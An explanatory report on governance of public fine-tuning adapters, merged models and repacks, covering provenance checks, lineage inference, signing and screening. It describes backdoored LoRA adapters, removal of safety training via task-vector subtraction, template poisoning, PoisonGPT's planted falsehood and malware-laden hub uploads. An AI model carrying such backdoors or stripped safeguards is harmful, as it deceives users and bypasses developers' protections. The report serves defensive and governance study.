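# Governance gaps around publicly shared fine-tuning adapters and merged models

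## What adapters and merged models are, and who handles them

A fine-tuning adapter is a small file that changes how an existing artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. A merged model, or merge, is a new model made by combining the numbers inside two or more others. People make both cheaply and publish them on hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where users upload and download models. Many of these uploads have ordinary uses, such as adding a drawing style or a specialist vocabulary. Some have hidden behaviour, some lack the safety training of the original model, and some are made for abuse. Governing them means deciding who must check a file, who may restrict it and who is responsible for it when several strangers each made a part.

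### Weights, open-weight models and fine-tuning

A language model or image generator is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, which software arranges in tables called matrices. When a user types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another, and turns the result back into text. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights in small steps over a huge body of examples until the output is good enough. The weights are unlabeled, and a person who opens the file cannot tell from them what the model will do.

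Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and alter without the developer's involvement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone who downloads one therefore has, at best, a partial record of how the model was made.

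Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a file as large as the original. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, each new version took up 350 gigabytes.

### How an adapter works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, removed most of that cost. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them. They guessed that the correction a new task needs has a simple structure, simple enough for the product of two thin matrices to express it. For one weight matrix W, the adapted matrix W' is

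W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. The modifier picks a small number called the rank, say 8. B then has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the adapter for this matrix has 65,536, or 0.39% of the original count. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 table of changes, but the changes are constrained because every row is a mixture of A's eight rows. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like its base until training changes B.

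The savings are even larger across a whole model, because modifiers often adapt only some of its matrices. With rank 4 and two kinds of matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a GPT-3 variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Most adapters on public hubs are LoRAs. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "share-and-play" culture in which users post LoRAs, download other people's and load several at once. It gives the example of an adapter of about 10 megabytes for Meta's 14-gigabyte Llama 2 model.

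An adapter works only with a base model, because it stores B and A, while the model's output depends on W plus their product. Hu and colleagues point out that their 35-megabyte file still needs the 350-gigabyte model when it is used. An adapter also needs the particular base model it was trained on. It will not load on a model with matrices of another size, and on an unrelated model of the same size its correction has no reliable effect, because training fitted it to different weights. Anyone who wants to judge what an adapter does must therefore obtain the right base model and run the two together.

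The modifier can also add the correction to W once and publish the result, W', as a complete model. W' runs as fast as W. Anyone who has the original W can subtract it from W' to recover the correction, but to everyone else the upload looks like any other full-size model.

### How a merge works

Merging starts from the same idea, that a fine-tuned model equals its base plus a set of changes. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and treated the difference as an object that one can add, scale or subtract. The simplest merge takes the base weights and adds each parent's difference, multiplied by a number that the merger chooses. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes it with a separate multiplier for every parent. For two parents,

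merge = base + λ₁ × (parent 1 − base) + λ₂ × (parent 2 − base)

Take a toy model with three weights and set both multipliers to 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Parent 1 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Parent 2 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Parent 1 − base | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Parent 2 − base | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Merge | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The merge keeps half of parent 1's change to the first weight and half of parent 2's change to the second. The parents' changes to the third weight are opposite and cancel out, so it returns to the base value and neither modifier's work on it survives. In a real model this happens across billions of weights, and the person merging the models learns what survived only by testing.

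An ordinary computer can do the arithmetic. With two parents, it takes two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions per weight, or about 48 billion operations for a model with 8 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, training also takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a two-parent merge needs roughly as much computation as training on a single token. Developers of base models train on trillions of tokens. Most of the merging time goes into reading and writing files, and the person merging the models needs no training data.

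A merged model can keep most of the accuracy of the models it combines. When Ilharco and colleagues added the differences of two specialised image classifiers, the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy; with eight classifiers, it kept 91.2%. They also searched Hugging Face for other people's compatible models, found 427 candidates, and added the most helpful one to each of their own fine-tuned language models. Average scores on four tasks rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, but the people who had made those models did not have to take part or even know. Subtracting a difference can remove a behaviour. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on toxic comments and subtracted the difference from the original, and the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The operation is the same when the behaviour removed is one that people want to keep.

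This simple recipe requires parents with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of matrices. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, lists other techniques that people use to modify models, including splitting them and splicing layers from different ones. It adds that the documentation is often incomplete.

### Repacks

A third kind of derivative, the repack, is a copy of a model compressed or converted to run on ordinary hardware, and it is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. The smallest version of Llama 2 takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. Many people can run a model only as a repack.

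Ritch measured how far rounding and other edits move a model's weights, on a scale where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart. Rounding to 8 bits moved a small model by 0.020, about as far as a hundred steps of fine-tuning (0.018). Rounding to 4 bits moved it by 0.258. These distances don't measure differences in behaviour, and a rounded model usually acts much like the original, but testing the original doesn't fully test the file that people download. Finding all the repacks of a model also takes some guesswork. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had no single flag for quantized models, so the study searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

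### How many there are

Hugging Face, the largest hub, held more than 3 million public models in late 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the first seven months of 2026, or some 2,500 models a day, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 that cites the company's summer report. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed part of the growth to more users making their own fine-tunes and adapters.

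Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how many derivatives one base can have. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's figure of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. 凤凰网科技 reported that the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that pace. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. The hub's number is safer for models published there, though it is unlikely to include derivatives whose makers never named their base.

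Derivative models can themselves be modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One modest base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct offspring were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had offspring. Across the hub, merges were much rarer than other derivatives, and adapters and repackaged models seldom had derivatives. Long chains still matter in use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin.

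Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. In the summer figures, 1.5% of model repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A hub that examined only those 44,000 would cover nearly all downloads. This is a good reason to start there when looking for hidden flaws in popular files, but a weak one when looking for adapters that make sexual images of a particular person, since these can do harm with a single download.

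### Who handles a derivative

Up to six parties handle a model between its first training run and the person reading its output. They see different things, and each can change only part of the result.

| Role | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Their own training data, methods and tests; derivatives that name the base | The original weights and licence, and later versions; not copies already downloaded |
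| Modifier | The base weights and their own training data; rarely the base model's data | Any weight, and the description of the upload |
| Merger | The parents' weights and descriptions; rarely anyone's training data | The choice of parents and how much each counts |
| Redistributor | The model they convert | Precision, file format and packaging |
| Hub | Uploaded files, accounts and download traffic; not what people do with a model at home | Whether a page stays up, who may download, what labels it carries |
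| Deployer | Their own users' requests and the model's answers | Which model to run, its instructions, and filters around it |
| User | The answers | Their own requests, and whether to go on using the service |

One person often fills several of these roles. A hobbyist who trains an adapter, merges it with another and runs the result at home acts as modifier, merger, deployer and user. Companies combine roles too. Unsloth, the account behind the third-largest group of derivatives in the summer report, publishes both quantized copies and builds ready for fine-tuning. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each released more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, many of them versions tuned to their own hardware.

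In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and called Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data there. If the deal closes, Nvidia would set the rules for a platform where it also develops, modifies and redistributes models.

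### Four kinds of harmful upload

People who discuss "malicious models" often mean quite different things, and the remedies differ with them.

- Files that run malicious code. Some formats for storing models can contain program instructions, which run when the user loads the file. The attack targets the user's computer, and the model may work perfectly well.
- Backdoored weights. The file is clean as software, but the model switches to hidden behaviour when its input contains a certain trigger. Liu and colleagues showed that an adapter can carry a backdoor and still do its advertised job, and they warn that users cannot directly verify whether someone has tampered with its weights.
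- Safety-stripped models. Someone has deliberately removed the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified more than 11,000 language models on Hugging Face that lack such protection, a broader group that also takes in models that never had it.
- Models made for an abusive purpose, such as an image adapter trained to produce sexual pictures of a real person without consent, or of children.

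Malicious code and backdoors work by deceiving the person who downloads the file. That person wants them found, so a reliable scanner would solve most of the problem. Safety-stripped and abusive models usually do what their makers advertise, and people download them for that reason. The people these models harm never handled the file. Detection helps less here because the label often reveals what the model is, and someone still has to decide what the hub will host. An upload can also belong to more than one kind. For example, a safety-stripped model may contain a backdoor, and its users are in a weak position to complain.

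### Shared behaviour, divided control

Different parties supply the parts of the merge formula. The base weights come from one developer, each difference from a different modifier, and the multipliers from a merger who may have trained nothing. A redistributor then rounds the resulting weights, and a deployer adds instructions that none of the others has seen. The finished model could give a patient dangerous advice even if the base developer tested the original thoroughly and the modifiers tested their own versions. Merging creates a new set of weights, which goes untested unless the merger or the deployer tests it.

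The ability to prevent or repair the harm is also split among several parties. The base developer knows the most about the original model but cannot recall it. The modifier knows what went into the fine-tuning but may be anonymous. The hub can take the model's page down, but according to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them. The deployer can stop serving the model immediately but often does not know whose work it contains.

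## Establishing and recording where an upload came from

To find out whose work a file contains, a deployer can read which base model and parents the uploader declares, test that declaration against the weights, check who signed the file, and record the results. On Hugging Face, the first step usually fails because most uploaders have declared neither.

### Reading the declaration

An uploader on Hugging Face can name a model's parents in the "base_model" field of the model card's metadata. An adapter also comes with a small settings file that names its base, and the training software normally fills this in. The title and description may mention a base too, and these sources can disagree. The settings file deserves the most weight because it usually dates from the training run, while people write descriptions later and for an audience.

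*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a paper about a tool for checking models' ancestry, points out that the metadata field is optional and unverified. It cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the hub's models had no documented parent.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons, based on a survey of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face ("producers") and 95 developers on GitHub who build software with such models ("consumers"). The table shows the share of each group that reported each practice or obstacle.

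| | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Have traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Obstacle: the information is scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Obstacle: the creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Obstacle: several overlapping modifications, hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Check the base model through the hub's own metadata | 60.0% | 40.0% |
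| Check it through the publisher's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Check it by manual audit or by inspecting the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

People therefore check lineage mostly by reading incomplete metadata written by others. Nearly two thirds of producers said that deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while about one in ten said the same of confidential details about the base model. Only 22% fully documented more than four fifths of their models.

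Producers and consumers want different remedies. Producers' top three were a standard way of naming models, enforced version numbers and a graph of each model's ancestry. Consumers wanted a mandatory template for model cards and a requirement to disclose the models an upload depends on, followed by standard names. Ajibode and colleagues see a trade-off behind this difference, since any work producers skip at release falls to consumers later.

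The survey is small, and only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers replied. The team could email only people with a public address on a linked GitHub profile, which left 5,981 of the 90,351 producers it had identified. Uploaders who hide their identity are therefore probably almost absent from the results.

### Testing the declaration against the weights

The quickest way to test a declared base model is to check whether the shapes of the adapter's matrices fit it. If they do not, the declaration is wrong. A fit is only weak evidence that the declaration is right, because successive versions of a model often have identical shapes. For example, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same shapes, so an adapter for one loads on the other without an error.

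Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, ran into this problem while studying how much a model forgets when someone merges adapters into it. They had picked six public adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and they put each through two checks. The base named in the settings file had to match the intended base exactly, and the adapter had to change the weights by more than a trivial amount. They measured the change as

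size = √(sum of the squares of every number in s × BA, over all adapted matrices)

where BA is the adapter's correction and s is a scaling factor from its settings file. An adapter needed a size above 1.0. Four passed, with sizes from 1.07 to 16.62, and two failed.

One of the failures, advertised as a coding specialist, had a size of 0.02, so it was practically empty. On every benchmark the team tried, the model scored within half a percentage point of its score without the adapter. The other had a size of about 46. Its hub page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file and repository title named Llama 3 as the base, a mismatch anyone could have caught by comparing two strings of text.

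The team then added the adapters to the base model at full strength and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

| Adapters added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| The four that passed | 61.5% |
| The four, plus the near-empty adapter | 61.2% |
| The four, plus the wrong-base adapter | 38.1% |
| The four, plus both | 36.7% |

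The near-empty adapter did no measurable harm, but it gave no benefit to a user who chose it for its coding skill. The wrong-base adapter lowered performance by 23.4 percentage points. Aharon and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the mismatch, but they report no test of the same adapter on Llama 3. Its correction was also nearly three times as large as any passing adapter's, so size may account for part of the damage. Even the four sound adapters lowered performance by nine points when added at full strength, and in a separate run the loss almost disappeared when the team halved each correction.

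The damage appeared only on the full test. On ten short prompts, the wrong-base adapter changed the model's output about as much as the sound adapters did, and the replies were coherent, so a brief trial would not have revealed the problem.

Aharon and colleagues also drew 80 adapters from search results for two base models, and only six passed. Of the other 74, eighteen would not load. Most of the rest were made for a different version of the base model from the one the team was checking, and many of those presumably work well on their own base. The figure reflects what happens when someone searches for "mistral 7b", takes an adapter from the results and loads it on Mistral's version 0.3. None of the 40 adapters in the Mistral half of the sample declared version 0.3 as its base.

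Both checks are narrow. An adapter with the right base model and a substantial correction can still contain a backdoor, as the team acknowledges. A dishonest uploader can also enter any base model in the settings file.

A hash, or file fingerprint, is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, so if two uploads under different names have the same hash, they are the same file. A hash also identifies which version somebody examined, since uploaders can replace files later. Aharon and colleagues published a hash for each of their six adapters for this reason. But a hash cannot show that two files are similar, because even one step of fine-tuning gives a model an unrelated hash.

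### Inferring parents from the weights alone

Because fine-tuning moves a model's weights so little, ancestry leaves a trace in the numbers, and researchers have built several tests for it.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights at the same positions in every model so that they can be compared directly. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes roughly two minutes. It then measures the cosine between two sets of sampled weights, which is near 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit repack of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines the cosine with three other measures to estimate the probability that a model descends from each of the 37 base models in its reference collection.

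They tested it on real models whose publishers had documented the parentage. It picked the right parent for all 13 models that counted towards the score. Among 107 pairings of models with no shared ancestry, the highest score was 0.66, below the 0.90 the tool requires to report a match. They interpret this as "no errors at this scale". *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also reports error-free results for a different method. In its benchmarks, that method's score ranked every descendant made by fine-tuning, merging in a LoRA, pruning or quantization above every unrelated model. The method also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 models into three related models and seven unrelated ones.

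Most such scores are symmetric, so they can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats direction as a separate problem that begins once a family is known. A method called MoTHer tries to find the direction by linking the models whose weights are closest and then orienting each link by how many extreme values the weights contain, a number that tends to shift one way during training. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that MoTHer needs the weights, so it cannot be used on a model offered only through a website.

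Some derivatives escape these tests. Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers, leaves no link between the two sets of weights. Someone can also rearrange a model's weights to defeat direct comparison without changing how the model behaves, although one of Bin Adil and Aamir's measures resists this. A standalone adapter holds only a correction, which gives the methods very little to compare, so the settings file remains the main evidence.

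Merges are harder, because the question is which parents went in and how much each counted. Bin Adil and Aamir answer it by running the merge formula backwards. They look for the multipliers that best satisfy

merge − base ≈ β₁ × (parent 1 − base) + β₂ × (parent 2 − base)

In the three-weight toy model described earlier, the merge differs from its base by 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Parent 1 differs by 0.4, 0 and −0.2, and parent 2 by 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The first weight gives β₁ = 0.5, the second gives β₂ = 0.5, and the third confirms both, so an investigator who has both parents recovers the recipe exactly. If the investigator does not know about parent 2 and fits parent 1 alone, the best fit is β₁ = 0.4, which is wrong and accounts for only part of the change.

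The same thing happens with real models. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the published multipliers were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it did not certify Monarch as a merge, partly because two of the parents were almost alike and partly because the merging method had randomly discarded some of each parent's changes. For AlphaMonarch, a later model that descends directly from Monarch, the tool gave Monarch all the weight when it was among the candidates. When only more distant ancestors were listed, the tool spread the weight among them and assigned 0.44 to one.

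The investigator therefore has to name the candidate parents. The tool's ordinary scan misses most merges, because it flags a possible merge only when it finds parents from two different families, and people mostly merge fine-tunes of the same base. Weight analysis is good at confirming or refuting a named parent, but much less good at finding the unnamed parents of a merge.

Statistical evidence of derivation also needs careful wording. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of a Huawei model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure, and the reported correlation means little without that baseline. Bin Adil and Aamir print the baseline next to every result and describe a match as "statistically consistent with derivation",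 which stops short of an accusation.

### How signing works

The weights may reveal a model's ancestors, but they cannot reveal who published it. Digital signatures address that question, in four stages.

1. Hashing. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including settings and other supporting files, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. Binding to an identity. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. With Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, the publisher logs in through an existing account instead of guarding a key for years. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a key to that account.
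3. Logging. Sigstore enters the event in a public log called Rekor. An account holder who watches the log can notice a signature that somebody else made in their name.
4. Verification. After the download, the user tells the checking software whose signature to expect. The software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. One altered byte makes the check fail.

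The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a common format for signing AI models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole release and sits in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. The format accepts Sigstore logins, company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys.

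Signing the whole release matters because a language model comes with a template, the text that the software wraps around each user's request, and anyone who edits it can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that succeeds when the publisher has signed only the weights and fails when the user verifies a signature over the whole release. It adds that publishers on open hubs rarely sign everything.

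The fourth stage depends on the user more than it may seem to, because someone who accepts any valid signature will also accept an impostor's. Checking a hash without asking who vouches for it has a similar flaw. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days*, which is about ordinary software, that such a check shows that the bytes are the same as before, but not whether they were ever the right ones.

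The adopters so far are mostly large companies that sign their own models. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them there with a badge. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, though it still describes the feature as experimental on its *Signature verification* page. Google's prototype for its hub Kaggle, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), was closer to what a public hub would need. It signed each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity, so uploaders did not have to do anything new. Kaggle then displayed whether the signature was valid.

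*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that publishers do sign their models but that checking a model on download is still a manual job. Red Hat sells a component that automates the check for companies that install and configure it. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends that hubs verify every signed upload. This would probably do more good than another company signing its own models, because a signature protects users only if someone checks it.

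### Where a valid signature falls short

If a modifier trains a backdoor into an adapter and signs it properly, every check succeeds, because the file does come from that modifier and nobody has altered it since. CoSAI acknowledges this and treats a signature as a claim by a named party, which is only as trustworthy as that party. The signature becomes useful after somebody discovers the backdoor by other means. The signer cannot easily disown the file, and users can look for everything else that the same identity signed and stop trusting it.

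An uploader's identity may be stolen. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when a software registry signs whatever it receives, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Short-lived certificates should limit the damage, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent permission to sign.

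A parent's signature covers only the parent's own bytes, so it does not carry over to a merge. Whoever makes the merge has to sign the result and can list the parents' hashes in the signed statement, which CoSAI calls signature chaining. If one parent is unsigned, its hash still identifies the file used, but nobody vouches for that file. For gaps of this sort, CoSAI advises keeping whatever partial verification remains. That is reasonable for record-keeping, but it gives little assurance about behaviour, because the merge adds the unsigned parent's changes to the same weights as the other parents' changes. A deployer should treat such a merge as a file of unknown origin. The deployer can still check whether the recipe was reported honestly, because merging is arithmetic that anyone with the parents, the multipliers and the same software can repeat and compare with the published result.

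Repacks break the record of where a model came from more often than anything else, because so many people run them in place of the original. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers. They checked whether each repository recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the published file exactly and so confirm that it came from the original weights. None of the 198 repositories with a usable file did.

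The weights and calibration data were obtainable for as many as 148 of them, but none had a record of how the redistributor's conversion software had been built, and the GGUF format has no field for it. The build can affect the weights because some builds round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. When two ways of scaling a block of weights are almost equally good, that tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and therefore the numbers it stores. Two honest people can convert the same model and get files with different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated.

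A result of zero also sounds worse than it is, because it reflects missing records, and files with missing records can sometimes still be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose pages disclosed more than most. Using only the disclosed information, they reproduced one. After adding two details, the build's rounding behaviour and the precision chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor. Redistributors could publish both details with almost no effort. Switching off one compiler option also made results from different machines match in nearly all the tests, with no measurable loss of quality.

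Until redistributors do this, signing the converted file is a weak substitute, because a redistributor who adds a backdoor during conversion can still produce a valid signature. Rebuilding the file from the original weights would expose the tampering, but it would also reproduce any flaw already in those weights.

Anonymous uploaders can also sign their files, because the OpenSSF format accepts a key with no name attached. The key shows that the same person published several files, and users may come to trust it over time. But anyone can create a new key in seconds, so a person with a bad record can start again. Sigstore's usual login gives uploaders less privacy, because its public log stores identities as well as signatures, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. If an uploader logs in by email, their address may stay in that log permanently. Using the hub account as the identity, as Kaggle's prototype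 did, is a sensible compromise. Users see a stable pseudonym, and only the hub holds the person's registration details.

### Keeping the record

The software industry uses a standard document, the bill of materials, to list what went into a product. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model, listing its parent models, data sets, software and licences in a machine-readable form. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, whose version 3.0 has a section for AI. A company can act on such a file automatically. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a server cluster that read the bill of materials and rejected a model because of its licence, even though it was correctly signed.

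Anyone can write a false bill of materials. A signed statement of how a model was made, called a provenance attestation, makes the signer accountable for its contents. In CoSAI's general form, identity A declares that process P produced model X from inputs I. An early draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would have such statements record the hashes of the source weights, the converted file and the conversion tool. Liu and Tsai found that neither this draft nor the other specifications they examined would require the calibration data, which is needed to rebuild many repacks.

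The people who would have to fill in these documents are reluctant to do so. When Ajibode and colleagues asked which measures would meet the most resistance, 60% of producers and 34.7% of consumers named mandatory use of the SPDX profile. Tools that generate the bill automatically came third, named by 32% of producers and 20% of consumers. One producer compared tracing every data source to trying to "count every grain of sand on a beach". Consumers doubted the tools' accuracy. A tool cannot identify a model's training data from its weights, and it cannot copy the information from the parent model's documentation if that documentation is missing.

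A deployer need not wait for the uploader. A short record made at the time of download covers most of what an investigator would later want:

- the repository's name and exact version, the date, and a hash of every file;
- each declared parent with its version, and where the declaration appeared;
- the results of the checks on shape, base version and size, and the score and tool version of any weight comparison;
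- the signer's identity and the outcome of verification, or the fact that the file has no signature;
- for a merge, the method and multipliers, and for a repack, the conversion tool, its build settings and the calibration file;
- whatever remains unknown.

The last item is easy to leave out. A blank field could mean either that the file has no second parent or that nobody checked, and people may not remember which six months later.

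### Should hubs require uploaders to name the parents?

Almost every check described so far works better when the uploader has named the parent models. Only the uploader can name them without investigating, because anyone who merges models has to tell the software which files to combine. If the uploader leaves this information out, everyone who downloads the merge has to reconstruct it, and they may get it wrong if their list of possible parents is incomplete.

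Making the field optional also gives uploaders who want to hide a model's origin a reason to leave it blank. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict an uploader's explicit claim, because treating blanks as suspicious would implicate many careless but honest people. A mandatory field would force anyone hiding a model's origin either to tell the truth or to make a claim that others can test.

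Disclosure would also help after an incident. When someone finds a flaw in a base model, its declared descendants form a list of models to examine. The developers whom Ajibode and colleagues surveyed mostly respond to such news by testing their own model's behaviour, and seldom trace dependencies systematically. Testing can work for an obvious bias, but it is a poor way to look for a backdoor whose trigger the developers do not know.

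The main objection to requiring disclosure is the burden on volunteers. The survey supports it in part, since lack of time was the most common reason for poor documentation. But the three measures that respondents expected to meet the most resistance included full bills of materials and a rule that would put all versions of a model in one repository, not a disclosure requirement, which consumers ranked among the most useful measures. Naming a model's immediate parents takes a line or two, while tracing its whole ancestry could take days and may be impossible, because many creators never documented their own base. A workable rule would require uploaders to name only the immediate parents, with the version or hash of each, and would let them publicly answer "unknown". Some uploaders would abuse that option, but a hub could label or limit such models, and deployers could avoid them.

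A rule requiring uploaders to list the models that went into a file doesn't require them to identify themselves, so they can comply under a pseudonym. This weakens the objection that the rule threatens anonymity. However, if only one company has access to a parent model, naming that model suggests that the uploader works there, and someone who used leaked weights would have to admit it. Uploaders would have a much stronger objection if a hub also required identity checks, but that is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

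Enforcement appears to need little computing power. At two minutes per model, sampling the weights of the roughly 2,500 models that reach Hugging Face each day would take about 83 hours of machine time, or four computers running around the clock. The hub could then compare each sample with those of the declared parents. This check would catch false declarations for many full-size models in the formats that the tool reads. For standalone adapters and distilled models, the hub would still have to rely on the uploader's word.

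## Screening an upload for backdoors and malicious code

A deployer who knows where a file came from still has to check whether it is safe to run. It could contain code that attacks the computer when the file loads, or a backdoor in its weights. People have repeatedly uploaded files that run malicious code, but as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a backdoored adapter that did harm through its weights alone.

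### What people have found on the hubs

The largest recent case involved ordinary malware packaged with a model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that the security company discovered on 7 May. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its model card almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It had more than 200,000 downloads and was among the site's trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it, but the download count does not show how many people ran the script.

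Two days earlier, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) had described a repository presented as LoRA weights. When Ali loaded its two weight files in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, read system files, connected to outside servers and collected environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The repository's name contained the word "test", so someone may have been trying out a method, but the files would have run the same commands on anyone's machine. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe but left it public.

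An upload from March 2026 was disguised as a Qwen2 language model but contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the upload was downloaded 108 times in three days, and that by then each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet run.

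Some flagged files are probably research, so a count of flagged files overstates the number of attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many flagged models apparently came from a South Korean research network. *Hugging Face*, a heise online news report on findings by the security firm ReversingLabs, describes two models with malicious code that the hub's scanning did not flag. One of them looked like a proof of concept.

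Researchers have also uploaded altered weights to a hub to show that it could be done. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The company uploaded the result, PoisonGPT, under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name and then disclosed the edit. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark, and no benchmark of general ability would have revealed the tampering. A signature check against the real publisher would have exposed the upload as fake. PoisonGPT was a full model, not an adapter, and all known backdoored adapters come from laboratories.

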